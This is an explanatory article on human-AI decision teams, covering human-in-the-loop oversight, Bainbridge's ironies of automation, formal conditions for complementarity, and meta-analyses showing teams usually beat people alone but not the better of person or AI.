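# When human-AI teams outperform people alone: oversight, attention and responsibility for critical decisions

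## What a human-AI team is, and the dispute over who should decide

A human-AI team is one or more people and an AI system whose combined work produces a decision or an action. In breast cancer screening, for example, software marks what looks abnormal on a mammogram. A radiologist then studies the same image, considers it alongside the patient's history and decides whether to order more tests.

People disagree about how to divide the work in teams like this one. Some argue that radiologists tire and lose concentration over a long list of mostly healthy scans, so the software should do more of the checking and perhaps make the decision too. Others argue that the decision must stay with the doctor, because somebody has to answer to the patient when a tumour goes unnoticed and software can't. The same disagreement exists in aviation, criminal justice and the use of weapons.

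### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on the subject describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information and acts on it. A person is in the loop when the system cannot act until that person approves or decides. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. People are out of the loop when nobody can watch the system and stop it in time. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, gives the example of a thermostat in an empty house, where the owner finds out how it performed after coming home.

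In the screening clinic, the radiologist is in the loop if no result leaves the hospital without the radiologist's signature. The radiologist is on the loop if the software sends "all clear" letters by itself, but the radiologist can stop a letter before it goes out.

An influential scale of automation from 2000 puts the two positions at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the two levels differ in kind. They call the person in the loop a gate and the person on the loop a switch, because if the person does nothing, the action is stopped in the first case and goes ahead in the second. The US Defense Department draws the line for autonomous weapons in the same place. Its directive, quoted in Alexander's *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025), counts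 a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override it.

Someone on the loop doesn't have to watch the system live. In the three-month study *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), people reviewed a system's work periodically. This scales more easily as systems do more on their own, but a late review usually can't change the decision under review, only how the system behaves next time.

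One person can also hold several positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a driver who must confirm each lane change (in the loop) and can override the car's choice of route (on the loop), but cannot stop an emergency braking manoeuvre because it is over too quickly. So one has to ask whether a human is in the loop for a particular decision, since it makes little sense to ask this about a whole system.

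### Three jobs under one word

"Oversight" covers many tasks. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists monitoring outputs, checking their accuracy, requesting explanations, adapting outputs, intervening in malfunctions and taking over manual control. In the dispute about who should decide, it helps to distinguish three jobs. Deciding means settling what the output will be. Monitoring means looking for errors in a decision that someone or something else is making, and stepping in after finding one. Answering for the result means explaining it afterwards, taking the blame if it was wrong and putting things right as far as possible.

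These jobs often fall to different people. A head of department may be accountable for a scan that only the radiologist and the software examined. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) recommends that every AI system have a documented human owner, "not a committee", who is accountable for its failures. RAND also wants organisations to decide, task by task, whether a person should approve the system's decisions or merely supervise them.

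One person can also do two of the jobs. Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a radiologist who overrides a wrong output in one case and also reports the pattern of errors to others who oversee the system as a whole. Baum and Laux see a conflict in such double roles, because a person whose action keeps a process running may be too involved to judge it impartially.

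They also distinguish approving from overseeing. A person who clicks "approve" on every case without looking is in the loop by any definition but oversees nothing. European law contains both ideas. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and lawyers widely read it as a call for a person in the loop. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. On Baum and Laux's reading, signing off on a case without reading it could satisfy the wording of Article 22 and still fail Article 14, and a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a careless person in the loop.

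Israel's Lavender system, for example, estimated how likely individuals in Gaza were to belong to a terrorist group. Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox, writing for the Modern War Institute, report that human analysts spent an average of twenty seconds on the final review of each resulting target package, and often checked only that the target was a man. The strike needed the analyst's approval, but it is much less clear that the analyst decided anything.

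### Augmentation and synergy

Whether a team performs well depends on what one compares it with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, separate two standards. Augmentation means that the team does better than the person alone. Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, means that the team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. A team can easily manage augmentation without synergy, as some invented figures show:

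Out of 100 scans, the radiologist alone reads 80 correctly, the AI alone reads 90 correctly, and the two together read 86 correctly.

The team gets six more scans right than the radiologist would and four fewer than the AI would. That could happen if the radiologist caught three of the AI's ten mistakes but overruled it on seven scans it had read correctly. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern across several hundred papers. On average, teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

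Augmentation is the relevant comparison when the AI cannot lawfully or safely act alone. If the law requires a doctor's decision, the hospital must choose between the radiologist alone, at 80 correct readings in every hundred, and the radiologist with the AI, at 86, so it should buy the software. If the AI may read scans by itself, the team should be compared with the AI's 90, and keeping the radiologist involved means four fewer correct readings in every hundred.

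Such counts give a missed cancer and a needless recall equal weight, and they do not show who is responsible for either. They also cannot settle by themselves whether the AI may act alone, which is a large part of the dispute.

### Bainbridge's ironies and Scharre's centaur

Both sides draw on ideas older than current AI. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, published *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on automated industrial plants with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the operator. But they still leave the operator every task they could not work out how to automate, along with the job of monitoring the automated ones.

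People are bad at watching for rare faults. Citing laboratory studies of attention from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. The job must therefore go to an automatic alarm, but operators won't notice when the alarm breaks if it has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a written log doesn't help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

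Even for an operator with perfect attention, monitoring the computer would be what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The plant uses a computer because it controls the process better than the operator can. It takes in more factors, more quickly, so no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough to control the process, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to assess those decisions.

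Operators also lose skills they no longer use, and when they must take over, conditions are likely to be abnormal and require more skill than usual. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest spending on training because operators so rarely have to step in. The work carries responsibility but is dull. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

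Her remedies included alarms on the alarms, a period of hands-on control in every shift, and practice on simulators. She added that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a speed they can follow, even where that is less efficient. She did not expect people to disappear from such systems, partly because the public would not accept high-risk ones without them. Thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend heavily on technology and found that the ironies remained, although the machines had become faster and more reliable.

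Scharre instead asked what people contribute to a weapon system, and the report distinguishes three roles. As an essential operator, the person does something the weapon needs to work properly. As a moral agent, the person judges whether force is appropriate, for instance whether destroying a target is worth the likely harm to civilians. As a fail-safe, the person can alter or halt the operation if the weapon malfunctions or circumstances change.

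Scharre illustrates all three with an incident from the Kosovo war. On 17 April 1999, an American aircrew launched a missile at the reported position of a mobile radar in Serbia. The weapons officer steered it remotely using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the missile into an empty field. The officer had guided the weapon, judged that a church was not worth destroying, and called off an attack based on wrong information.

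Machines can take over some of these roles while people keep the others. A satellite-guided bomb steers itself, but the crew can still abort the strike if the bomb has a data link and they can see the target area. Life-support machines keep a patient alive while people make the moral judgement about whether to continue. Scharre describes airline pilots as now largely fail-safes. The essential operator's role is the easiest to automate, and a machine may well fill it better than a person. Scharre expected the other two roles to be far harder to hand over.

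Scharre uses the term "centaur" for a team that combines a machine's speed and precision with a person's flexibility and judgement. The term comes from chess. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which people and programs play on the same side. Scharre's military example is C-RAM, an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. The system tracks the projectiles and marks off the airspace around friendly aircraft, and a person verifies each target before the system fires.

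Scharre conceded in a footnote that in centaur chess, a human player with only 30 to 60 seconds for a move adds nothing and may introduce errors. He also conceded that as computers improved, people would probably stop contributing however much time they had. Sparrow and Henschke, in *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, doubt that the centaur image fits future armies. They expect "minotaurs", teams of people directed by a machine, named for the creature with a bull's head and a human body.

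### The two arguments

The case for giving machines more of the work starts from the limits of human attention.

1. People cannot stay alert for rare errors through long stretches of uneventful checking.
2. As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, so checking it turns into exactly that kind of work.
3. Machines do not tire, and they can apply the same check to every case.
4. When a tired person misses an error or overrules a correct answer, other people suffer the harm.
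5. A task should go to whoever, or whatever, performs it with the least harmful error.
6. Therefore machines should do more of the monitoring, and more of the deciding wherever they do it better.

Bainbridge is the classic source of the claim about attention, though her paper proposes giving machines only the alarms and the fastest responses. A critic could accept all the factual steps and still reject the fifth by arguing that it matters who makes a decision, as well as how often the decision is right.

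The case for keeping people in charge starts from responsibility.

1. Critical decisions, such as those over life, liberty and the use of force, need someone who can answer for them.
2. Only people can answer for a decision. A machine cannot accept blame or make amends.
3. A person can fairly answer only for a decision that he or she understood and had the power to change.
4. When a machine makes a critical decision by itself, there may be no such person, and the result is what philosophers call a responsibility gap.
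5. Therefore critical decisions should stay with people.

On the second step, Scharre told an audience at Stanford that an autonomous weapon is "no more a legal agent than an M16 rifle is" (Stanford News, *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*). The argument does not depend on machines being clumsy. Scharre (2017) asked which decisions in war we would still want people to make if we had all the technology we could imagine. The third step is more open to challenge because, as Alexander points out, a Marine commander is responsible for what troops do after they are deployed, even though the commander can no longer control them.

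Both conclusions can hold in the same clinic, since software could watch for missed tumours while the radiologist still makes the decision. They conflict when the radiologist only checks what the software has already decided. The radiologist can then fairly be held responsible for the result only if they understood the scan, and by the two-hundredth scan of the day they may hardly be looking.

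## The condition for two judges to be more accurate than one

In the invented example above, the radiologist reads 80 of 100 scans correctly and the AI reads 90. Suppose they give the same answer on 84 scans and different answers on 16. If they always keep an answer they share, working together changes nothing on those 84, including the ones they both get wrong. The team can therefore do better only on the other 16.

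Suppose the AI is right on 13 of those and the radiologist on three. A team that settled all 16 correctly would read 93 scans correctly, three more than the AI alone. But if the radiologist makes the final decision and accepts the AI's answer on only six of its 13, the team reads 86 correctly, as in the example.

A team that chooses between its two members' answers can therefore beat the more accurate member by at most the share of cases that only the less accurate member gets right. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how often only one side was right on 3,957 questions of the kind people face when they check AI systems, such as whether a model is being deceptive or a plan is unsafe. Panels of three people answered 62.5% correctly, and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. Only the panel was right on 12.7% of the questions and only the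 model on 15.5%, so always choosing the right answer when either side had it would have given 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried automatic rules for choosing, based mainly on how confident each side was, but across 260 configurations the rules scored on average 0.3 points below the better single source.

Combining human and AI answers improves accuracy less when the AI is much more accurate than the people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on a mixed set of questions. The people scored 49.9% and the model scored 68.9%. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and combining their answers added 0.4 percentage points to the model's score.

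### Eight patterns of right and wrong

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this reasoning into a test that anyone can run on a team's records. They write each decision as three digits, which show in order whether the person's own answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). For example, 101 means that the person was right, the AI was wrong and the final decision was right. The eight possible combinations are called "reliance patterns", and the table gives their counts for two clinical studies.

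| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both right, decision right | 947 | 6,464 |
| 000 | Both wrong, decision wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| 101 | Only the person right, decision right | 202 | 954 |
| 100 | Only the person right, decision wrong | 21 | 540 |
| 011 | Only the AI right, decision right | 46 | 827 |
| 010 | Only the AI right, decision wrong | 238 | 251 |
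| 110 | Both right, decision wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 001 | Both wrong, decision right | 1 | 245 |

Two conditions compare the patterns in which the person and the AI disagree. Writing Pr for the share of all decisions that follow a pattern, they are:

- **Human Correction:** Pr(101) > Pr(010). When the decision follows the person against the AI, the person is right more often than wrong.
- **Algorithmic Correction:** Pr(011) > Pr(100). When the decision follows the AI against the person, the AI is right more often than wrong.

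Suppose the final decision never departs from an answer the person and the AI share, so patterns 110 and 001 never occur. Campagner and colleagues prove that the team then achieves synergy if and only if both conditions hold. The proof subtracts the AI's accuracy, and then the person's, from the team's. The team is right and the AI wrong only in pattern 101, and the AI is right and the team wrong only in pattern 010, so the team's accuracy minus the AI's is Pr(101) − Pr(010). Likewise, the team's accuracy minus the person's is Pr(011) − Pr(100).

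So a team needs Human Correction to beat the AI and Algorithmic Correction to beat the person. If the AI is more accurate than the person, Human Correction is enough, because a team that beats the AI also beats the person. The imaginary radiologist above fails the test for Human Correction, having overruled the AI rightly on three scans and wrongly on seven.

Real teams do sometimes abandon an answer that both members gave. A doctor who sees an AI confirm a diagnosis may look again and change her mind. Theorem 4 in the same paper covers this with a penalty for throwing away shared right answers, less a credit for catching shared mistakes:

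penalty = Pr(110) − Pr(001)

The two kinds of correction succeed by margins of Pr(101) − Pr(010) for the person and Pr(011) − Pr(100) for the AI. The team has synergy exactly when both margins are larger than the penalty. This equivalence holds for any team, so it can't predict which teams will succeed, but it can help find where a team loses accuracy.

### Seven clinical studies and the dominance trap

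Campagner and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies. In all of them, clinicians gave a diagnosis on their own, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Five used a simulated AI, including the knee study, in which radiologists classified lesions on MRI scans.

Human Correction fails there, because the radiologists' answer prevailed over the AI's 202 times when the radiologists were right and 238 times when they were wrong. Algorithmic Correction holds, because the AI's answer prevailed 46 times when the AI was right and 21 times when it was wrong. The radiologists also dropped 11 right answers and one wrong answer that they had shared with the AI. Out of 1,548 answers, the team got 15 more right than the radiologists alone and 46 fewer than the AI. The team was right 77% of the time, compared with 76% for the radiologists and 80% for the AI, which is augmentation without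 synergy.

In the colorectal study, endoscopists diagnosed lesions from video clips with a real AI tool. Both conditions hold, by 954 to 251 and by 827 to 540, and the endoscopists caught more shared mistakes than they created. The team's accuracy was 80%, against 77% for the endoscopists alone and 73% for the AI alone.

The knee team had more to gain. Someone who always chose correctly between the human's and the AI's answers would have scored about 95% on the knees and 87% on the colorectal clips. But the radiologists hardly distinguished between good and bad advice. According to the counts, they kept their own answer in 91% of the disagreements where it was right and in 84% of those where it was wrong. The endoscopists kept theirs in 64% and 23%, respectively. They gave up many right answers but still gained overall because they gave up wrong ones much more readily.

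Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies: the colorectal study, one of ulcerative colitis and one of spinal X-rays. In the colitis study, the team beat the clinicians by about 1.5 points, even though the clinicians rejected the AI's right answers twice as often as they accepted them. The spinal X-ray study had the largest gain, nine points. Only the general form of the theorem covers this study, because the orthopaedists abandoned 16 right answers they had shared with the AI and corrected only 10 shared wrong ones, a penalty of six. The margins of correction were 36 and 33, both well above that penalty. This was by far the smallest study, with 288 decisions.

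The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in the four studies without synergy, while the clinicians were slightly more accurate in the three with synergy. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They suggest that when an AI is much stronger, people come to rely on it and stop correcting it, so the team loses the benefit of a second opinion.

Their own counts don't fit that explanation very well. Clinicians who had stopped correcting the AI would often give up right answers for wrong ones, which is pattern 100. In all four failures, the more common mistake was 010, where clinicians overrode an AI that was right, so they corrected the AI too much, or at least on the wrong occasions. Pattern 010 outnumbered 100 by 238 to 21 for the knee scans, 102 to 12 for electrocardiograms, and 649 to 75 and 350 to 61 in two endoscopy studies.

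The trap is partly arithmetic, because an AI that is more accurate than the person is right in most of their disagreements. A person who stands firm equally often whether right or wrong will then fail Human Correction, however alert they are. Passing is harder with a stronger AI, since the person has to recognise the minority of disagreements in which the AI is wrong. Seven studies of different tasks can't show whether the AI's strength also makes people worse at recognising those cases.

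In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a much larger body of data. They reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. The AI and the person disagreed in about a third of all cases, made up of 21% in which the AI was right and 13% in which it was wrong. People adopted the right advice only 34% of the time and rejected the wrong advice 80% of the time.

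Multiplying these averages gives a rough estimate of the outcome. People gained about seven points by accepting right advice and lost fewer than three by accepting wrong advice, so the advice helped them. But pattern 101 makes up about 10% of cases and pattern 010 about 14%, so the team was less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found the same average result, augmentation without synergy, when they pooled 106 experiments in 2024.

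### Where useful disagreement comes from

A person can correct an AI only if the two make different mistakes. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) trace such differences to two sources. The person and the AI may have different information, as when a radiologist has talked to the patient, or different abilities, so that they draw different conclusions from the same image. The researchers tested each source in an experiment.

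To test the effect of extra information, they asked people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI that had only tabular data, such as size and city. One group saw the same data as the AI, and the other also saw a photograph of each house. The AI alone was off by $163,080 on average. Teams without the photograph were off by $160,095, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Teams with the photograph were off by $148,009, which was. Working alone, people with the photograph were much less accurate than the AI, with an average error of $200,510, but they improved the team's estimates because the photograph gave them information the AI lacked.

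In the experiment on abilities, people had to recognise objects in distorted pictures. Hemmer and colleagues trained one AI in the ordinary way and a second to do well on the pictures that people find hard. On the 15 pictures in the experiment, both AIs had an error rate of 27%, and people alone got about 30% wrong. Teams got 25% wrong with the ordinary AI and 15% wrong with the second. People also used the second AI better, achieving 89% of the gain available from choosing the right member's answer, compared with 58% with the ordinary AI.

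The experimenters picked the 15 pictures so that the two AIs would score the same. On the full test set, the complementary AI did worse, with 34% errors against 27%. This makes the result more interesting to buyers of such systems, because the AI that scores better alone may be the worse partner. It is hard to say how far the result applies to a less carefully chosen set of cases.

When a question has more than two possible answers, a team may also find one that neither member proposed. In an example from Hemmer and colleagues, a radiologist suspects a malignant tumour and the AI finds no tumour. Together they compare the suspicious region of the scan with the patient's history and reach the correct diagnosis, a benign tumour. Teams found such new answers on a few items in both experiments, but too rarely to make up for the cases where people turned the better of the two original answers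 into a worse one.

A hospital could also get a second opinion from another AI, which would be cheaper than a radiologist, but AI models tend to fail on the same cases. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested how well people and models spotted synthetic legal evidence in 999 images. The correlation between any two models' correctness was 0.66 to 0.84, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. Shi and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.41 between people's errors and a model's and 0.60 between those of Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Someone who always picked the right answer when people and one of these models differed would have scored 78% to 79% on held-out questions, compared with only 75% when picking between the two models.

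This advantage is easy to lose. When people in the same study saw Sonnet's candidate answers before giving their own, their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% for people without help. Their overall accuracy was about the same, because they did better on the questions Sonnet got right. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the gap, but the result is consistent with automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

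### When a team cannot win

Some teams cannot achieve synergy at all. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, sort cases into types, such as patients at different stages of a disease. On each type the person has one average error and the algorithm another, and Donahue and colleagues assume that the team's error lies somewhere between them. They then prove that synergy is impossible in each of these situations:

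- One member is at least as good as the other on every type of case.
- Neither member's error varies from type to type.
- The team gives the person's answer the same weight on every type.

A person can't add anything to an algorithm that is better at everything. With a fixed weight on each member, the team's average error is a weighted average of the two members' average errors, so it can't be lower than both.

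In their example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5. Two types of patient are equally common. On the first type the doctors' error is 1 and the algorithm's is 0.35, and on the second the doctors' error is 0.5 and the algorithm's is 0.65. If the doctors give three quarters of the weight to whichever of the two is more accurate on each type, the team's error is still 0.53, slightly worse than the algorithm's. If they instead give 90% of the weight to whichever is less accurate, the error rises to 0.79, and the team does worse than either member alone.

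Now spread the errors out but leave the averages alone, so that the doctors' errors are 1.15 and 0.35 and the algorithm's 0.2 and 0.8. With the same sensible weights the team's error falls to 0.45, and it has synergy. Donahue and colleagues state the general condition, for an algorithm that is better on average, as

(H − A) × E[w] < Cov(w, δₐ − δₕ)

Here H and A are the average errors of the human and the algorithm, w is the weight on the human's answer for a given type of case, and E[w] is its average. The two δs measure how far the algorithm's and the human's errors on that type lie above or below their own averages. Cov is the covariance, which is large when two quantities rise and fall together. So the person's weight must go up on the cases where the algorithm does unusually badly compared with the person. The more accurate the algorithm is than the person on average, the more closely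 the weight has to track those cases.

Even the successful team does worse than the doctors alone on patients of the second type, with an error of 0.46 instead of 0.35. Donahue and colleagues prove that, in their model, a team with synergy can never improve on the unaided person for every type of case.

Much depends on the assumption that the team's error in each case lies between its members' errors. This is reasonable when a doctor picks one of two diagnoses, but less so for numerical estimates, where one guess may be too high and the other too low, and their average may be better than both. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proves that weighted averages of such estimates can even be more accurate than always choosing the better estimate. A team that only picks one of the two answers cannot do that, but it can still achieve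 synergy, which only requires a lower average error across cases than either member's.

A team cannot always avoid these problems by trusting whichever member is more confident, even if both members judge their own reliability perfectly. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) assume that each member gives a calibrated probability, meaning that of all the cases given a 70% chance of cancer, exactly 70% turn out to be cancer. A fixed rule then turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no. They prove that any such rule will in some settings be less accurate than the worse member, unless it essentially always follows the same member.

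Suppose the AI gives a 95% probability of cancer on each of 100 scans, and 95 of the patients have it. The radiologist, who is generally less confident, might disagree with the AI only on the five patients who don't. The AI's 95% is accurate across the 100 scans, but it doesn't help the team choose between the two judgments on those five, because the more confident member is wrong each time.

The theorem has an exception for complete certainty. A calibrated member is never wrong when giving a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so it is always safe to let that member overrule the other. Peng and colleagues think this allows a workable division of labour, in which one side decides and the other steps in only for obvious mistakes. Otherwise the team needs more than the two probabilities, such as judges whose errors are independent, or records of how the two have performed together, from which it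 can learn whom to trust on which cases. Deferral, in which a system passes some cases to a person, can use such records.

People may also misjudge how much the AI's answer adds to what they already know. A physician might treat an AI's recommendation and a blood test as two separate pieces of evidence when the AI has already taken the blood test into account. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who double-count in this way. In the model, when the AI and the person share a moderate amount of information, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and a stronger one can produce synergy. If the AI keeps improving but people don't change how they use it, the AI alone eventually does best. Synergy lasts longer if people learn to use the advice better.

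### Past scores and reliable processes

Suppose a human-AI team read last year's scans more accurately than either member did. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that this alone doesn't give a patient good reason to accept the team's verdict today. They start from reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. On this view, the patient needs to know whether the team's way of working is reliable, and outperforming both members is only one piece of evidence about that.

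A process can be reliable without synergy, or the reverse. If an AI never makes a mistake, a doctor who simply passes on its answers is never wrong either, but no team can outperform the AI. A team that is right on 40% of cases outperforms two members who are each right on 30%, but it is still too unreliable to trust with a diagnosis.

Calculating any of the patterns above requires the right answers, which nobody has on the day of the decision. An endoscopist can't tell from a record of 954 good corrections and 251 bad ones whether to overrule the AI on the clip now on the screen.

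Ferrario and colleagues would still count past synergy as strong evidence if the gain was large, lasted and didn't depend on exhausting the people involved. They would add other evidence, such as tests on new groups of patients, results for each subgroup, staff training and a clear account of who is responsible. They don't offer a formula for weighing these, and say that the weights depend on the setting. But the objection matters in practice because last year's score describes a particular AI, used in a particular way by particular people. A hospital that updates the software therefore needs to check whether its doctors can still tell when the AI is wrong.

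## What experiments with human-AI teams have found

For older systems, the fullest evidence on human-AI teams is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. It found augmentation without synergy on average, meaning that teams did better than people alone but not better than whichever of the person or the AI did best alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found 5,126 papers in the literature from January 2020 to June 2023 and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments. They included only experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 results because many had several conditions or several measures of performance.

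These results came in different units, such as percentages of correct answers and sizes of error. Vaccaro and colleagues converted each one to Hedges' g, which expresses a difference as a number of standard deviations:

g = J × (team's average − comparison average) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. If radiologists' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means that the team scores five points higher than the baseline.

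Compared with people alone, the teams had an average g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team did better than about 74% of people working alone. But the teams did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a g of −0.23. The table breaks down this second figure, which measures synergy.

| Experiments | Synergy (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
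| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person better than AI alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something open-ended | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The teams' results depended most on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so a better AI could help only as far as the person relied on that output.

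In one of the pooled papers, the human-AI team did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than both the AI and people alone on another. Participants judged either hotel reviews, some of them fake, or photographs of birds. The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks, and the interface was the same. People alone scored 55% on the reviews, and the team scored 69%. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment.

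Both teams had room to beat the AI. If the person's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, at least one of them would be right on about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. But people who score 55% at telling fake reviews from real ones do little better than chance. When they are right and the AI is wrong, it is often by luck, which no one can learn to recognise.

The advantage for creative tasks is more tentative. It is based on 34 results, and the confidence interval includes zero, although the difference between creating and deciding was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think that writing a document or making an image often takes an idea, which the person can supply, and a lot of routine work to fill in the details, which the AI does well.

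Several things that designers care about made no significant difference, including whether the AI explained its answer, whether it displayed its confidence and what kind of people took part. Dividing the work between the person and the AI made no significant difference either, but only three of the experiments had assigned them separate parts of the task in advance, which is too few to test this well.

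The averages also combine very different outcomes. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation in the synergy results is not due to sampling error. A hospital therefore can't use the average of −0.23 to predict how well its own team is likely to perform.

### Explanations without feedback

The design of the experiments may have contributed to the result on explanations. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same 74 papers. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included a condition that gave this feedback.

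When participants got explanations from the AI but no feedback, synergy averaged −0.31. When they got both, it averaged 0.3, but that figure comes from only 24 results and its interval includes zero. Explanations may be useful mainly to people who can find out how often such explanations have been right.

None of the studies randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so Berger and colleagues can't rule out that the studies with feedback differed in some other way. Feedback is also often hard to arrange in real work. A radiologist who dismisses a shadow on a scan may not learn for years that it was a tumour.

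### The same pattern with generative AI

Most of the AI in those experiments classified or predicted things and could not write text or produce images. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues published a second meta-analysis, which covers only generative AI. It pools 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first one. The average augmentation was 0.53 and the average synergy was −0.35.

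The synergy figure is lower than in 2024, but the two confidence intervals mostly overlap, so this is not good evidence that teams have got worse, and there is no sign that they have improved. The figure is also based on only 171 of the results, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. The other studies can show that people work better with the AI, but not whether the AI would do as well alone.

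Dividing the work between the person and the AI was associated with better results this time, for both augmentation and synergy. Explanations were associated with higher augmentation. Both findings are correlations, and Vaccaro and colleagues tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, so the link between divided work and synergy (p = 0.031) could easily be due to chance. Still, it fits their earlier advice to give the AI only the parts of a task that it clearly does better. Malone told MIT Sloan that giving up on collaboration would be the wrong lesson for companies to draw, and that they need to learn which kinds work.

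In both meta-analyses, smaller experiments tended to report more augmentation. This is a common sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished, so the averages may somewhat overstate how much AI helps people. Neither meta-analysis found significant evidence of the same problem for synergy.

AI agents did almost all the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an AI from a different company re-examined another 30. That AI found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes it checked, but it disagreed with some of the decisions about which papers to include.

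### How help made people worse at correcting an AI

The meta-analyses show that teams fall short, but it is hard to tell how from pooled averages. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on their 3,957 safety questions, so their data can be used to examine the loss more closely.

Some raters had help from Sonnet, which proposed up to three answers with a short reason for each. Raters saw the answers in random order, without Sonnet's confidence in them. Other raters had help from Google's Gemini, which broke the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it had high confidence in and left the rest for the rater. Neither kind of help changed the three-person panels' overall accuracy much. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's and 64.5% with Gemini's. But the drop described above, from roughly 36% to roughly 21% on the questions that the model got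 wrong, appeared with both kinds of help.

Out of every 1,000 questions, Sonnet got about 347 wrong. Panels without help answered 127 of those correctly, and panels with help answered 71, a loss of 56. On the questions that Sonnet got right, help gained the panels about 48 correct answers. The two changes nearly cancel out in the panels' own score, but the loss matters more to a team that can also use Sonnet's answers, because Sonnet already had the 48 right and only the panels could supply the 56. If the team always chose the right answer when either Sonnet or the panel had it, it would score about 72.5% with assisted panels and 78.0% with unassisted ones.

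The raters may have stopped catching errors because Sonnet gave more persuasive reasons for the answer it ranked as most likely than for the others on its list. When that answer was wrong but the right one was also on the list, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception, and 16% on questions about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet ranked first, so they weren't simply following its ranking.

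In one case, a user asked a chatbot whether music could have bad effects on hormones. Two candidate replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking about a film the user had seen. The user preferred that reply, and so did all three raters who worked without help. Sonnet commented that the question seemed out of place, and all three raters who had its help chose the other reply. None of the raters could see the earlier conversation, where the film had presumably come up, so the comment would have sounded sensible to them.

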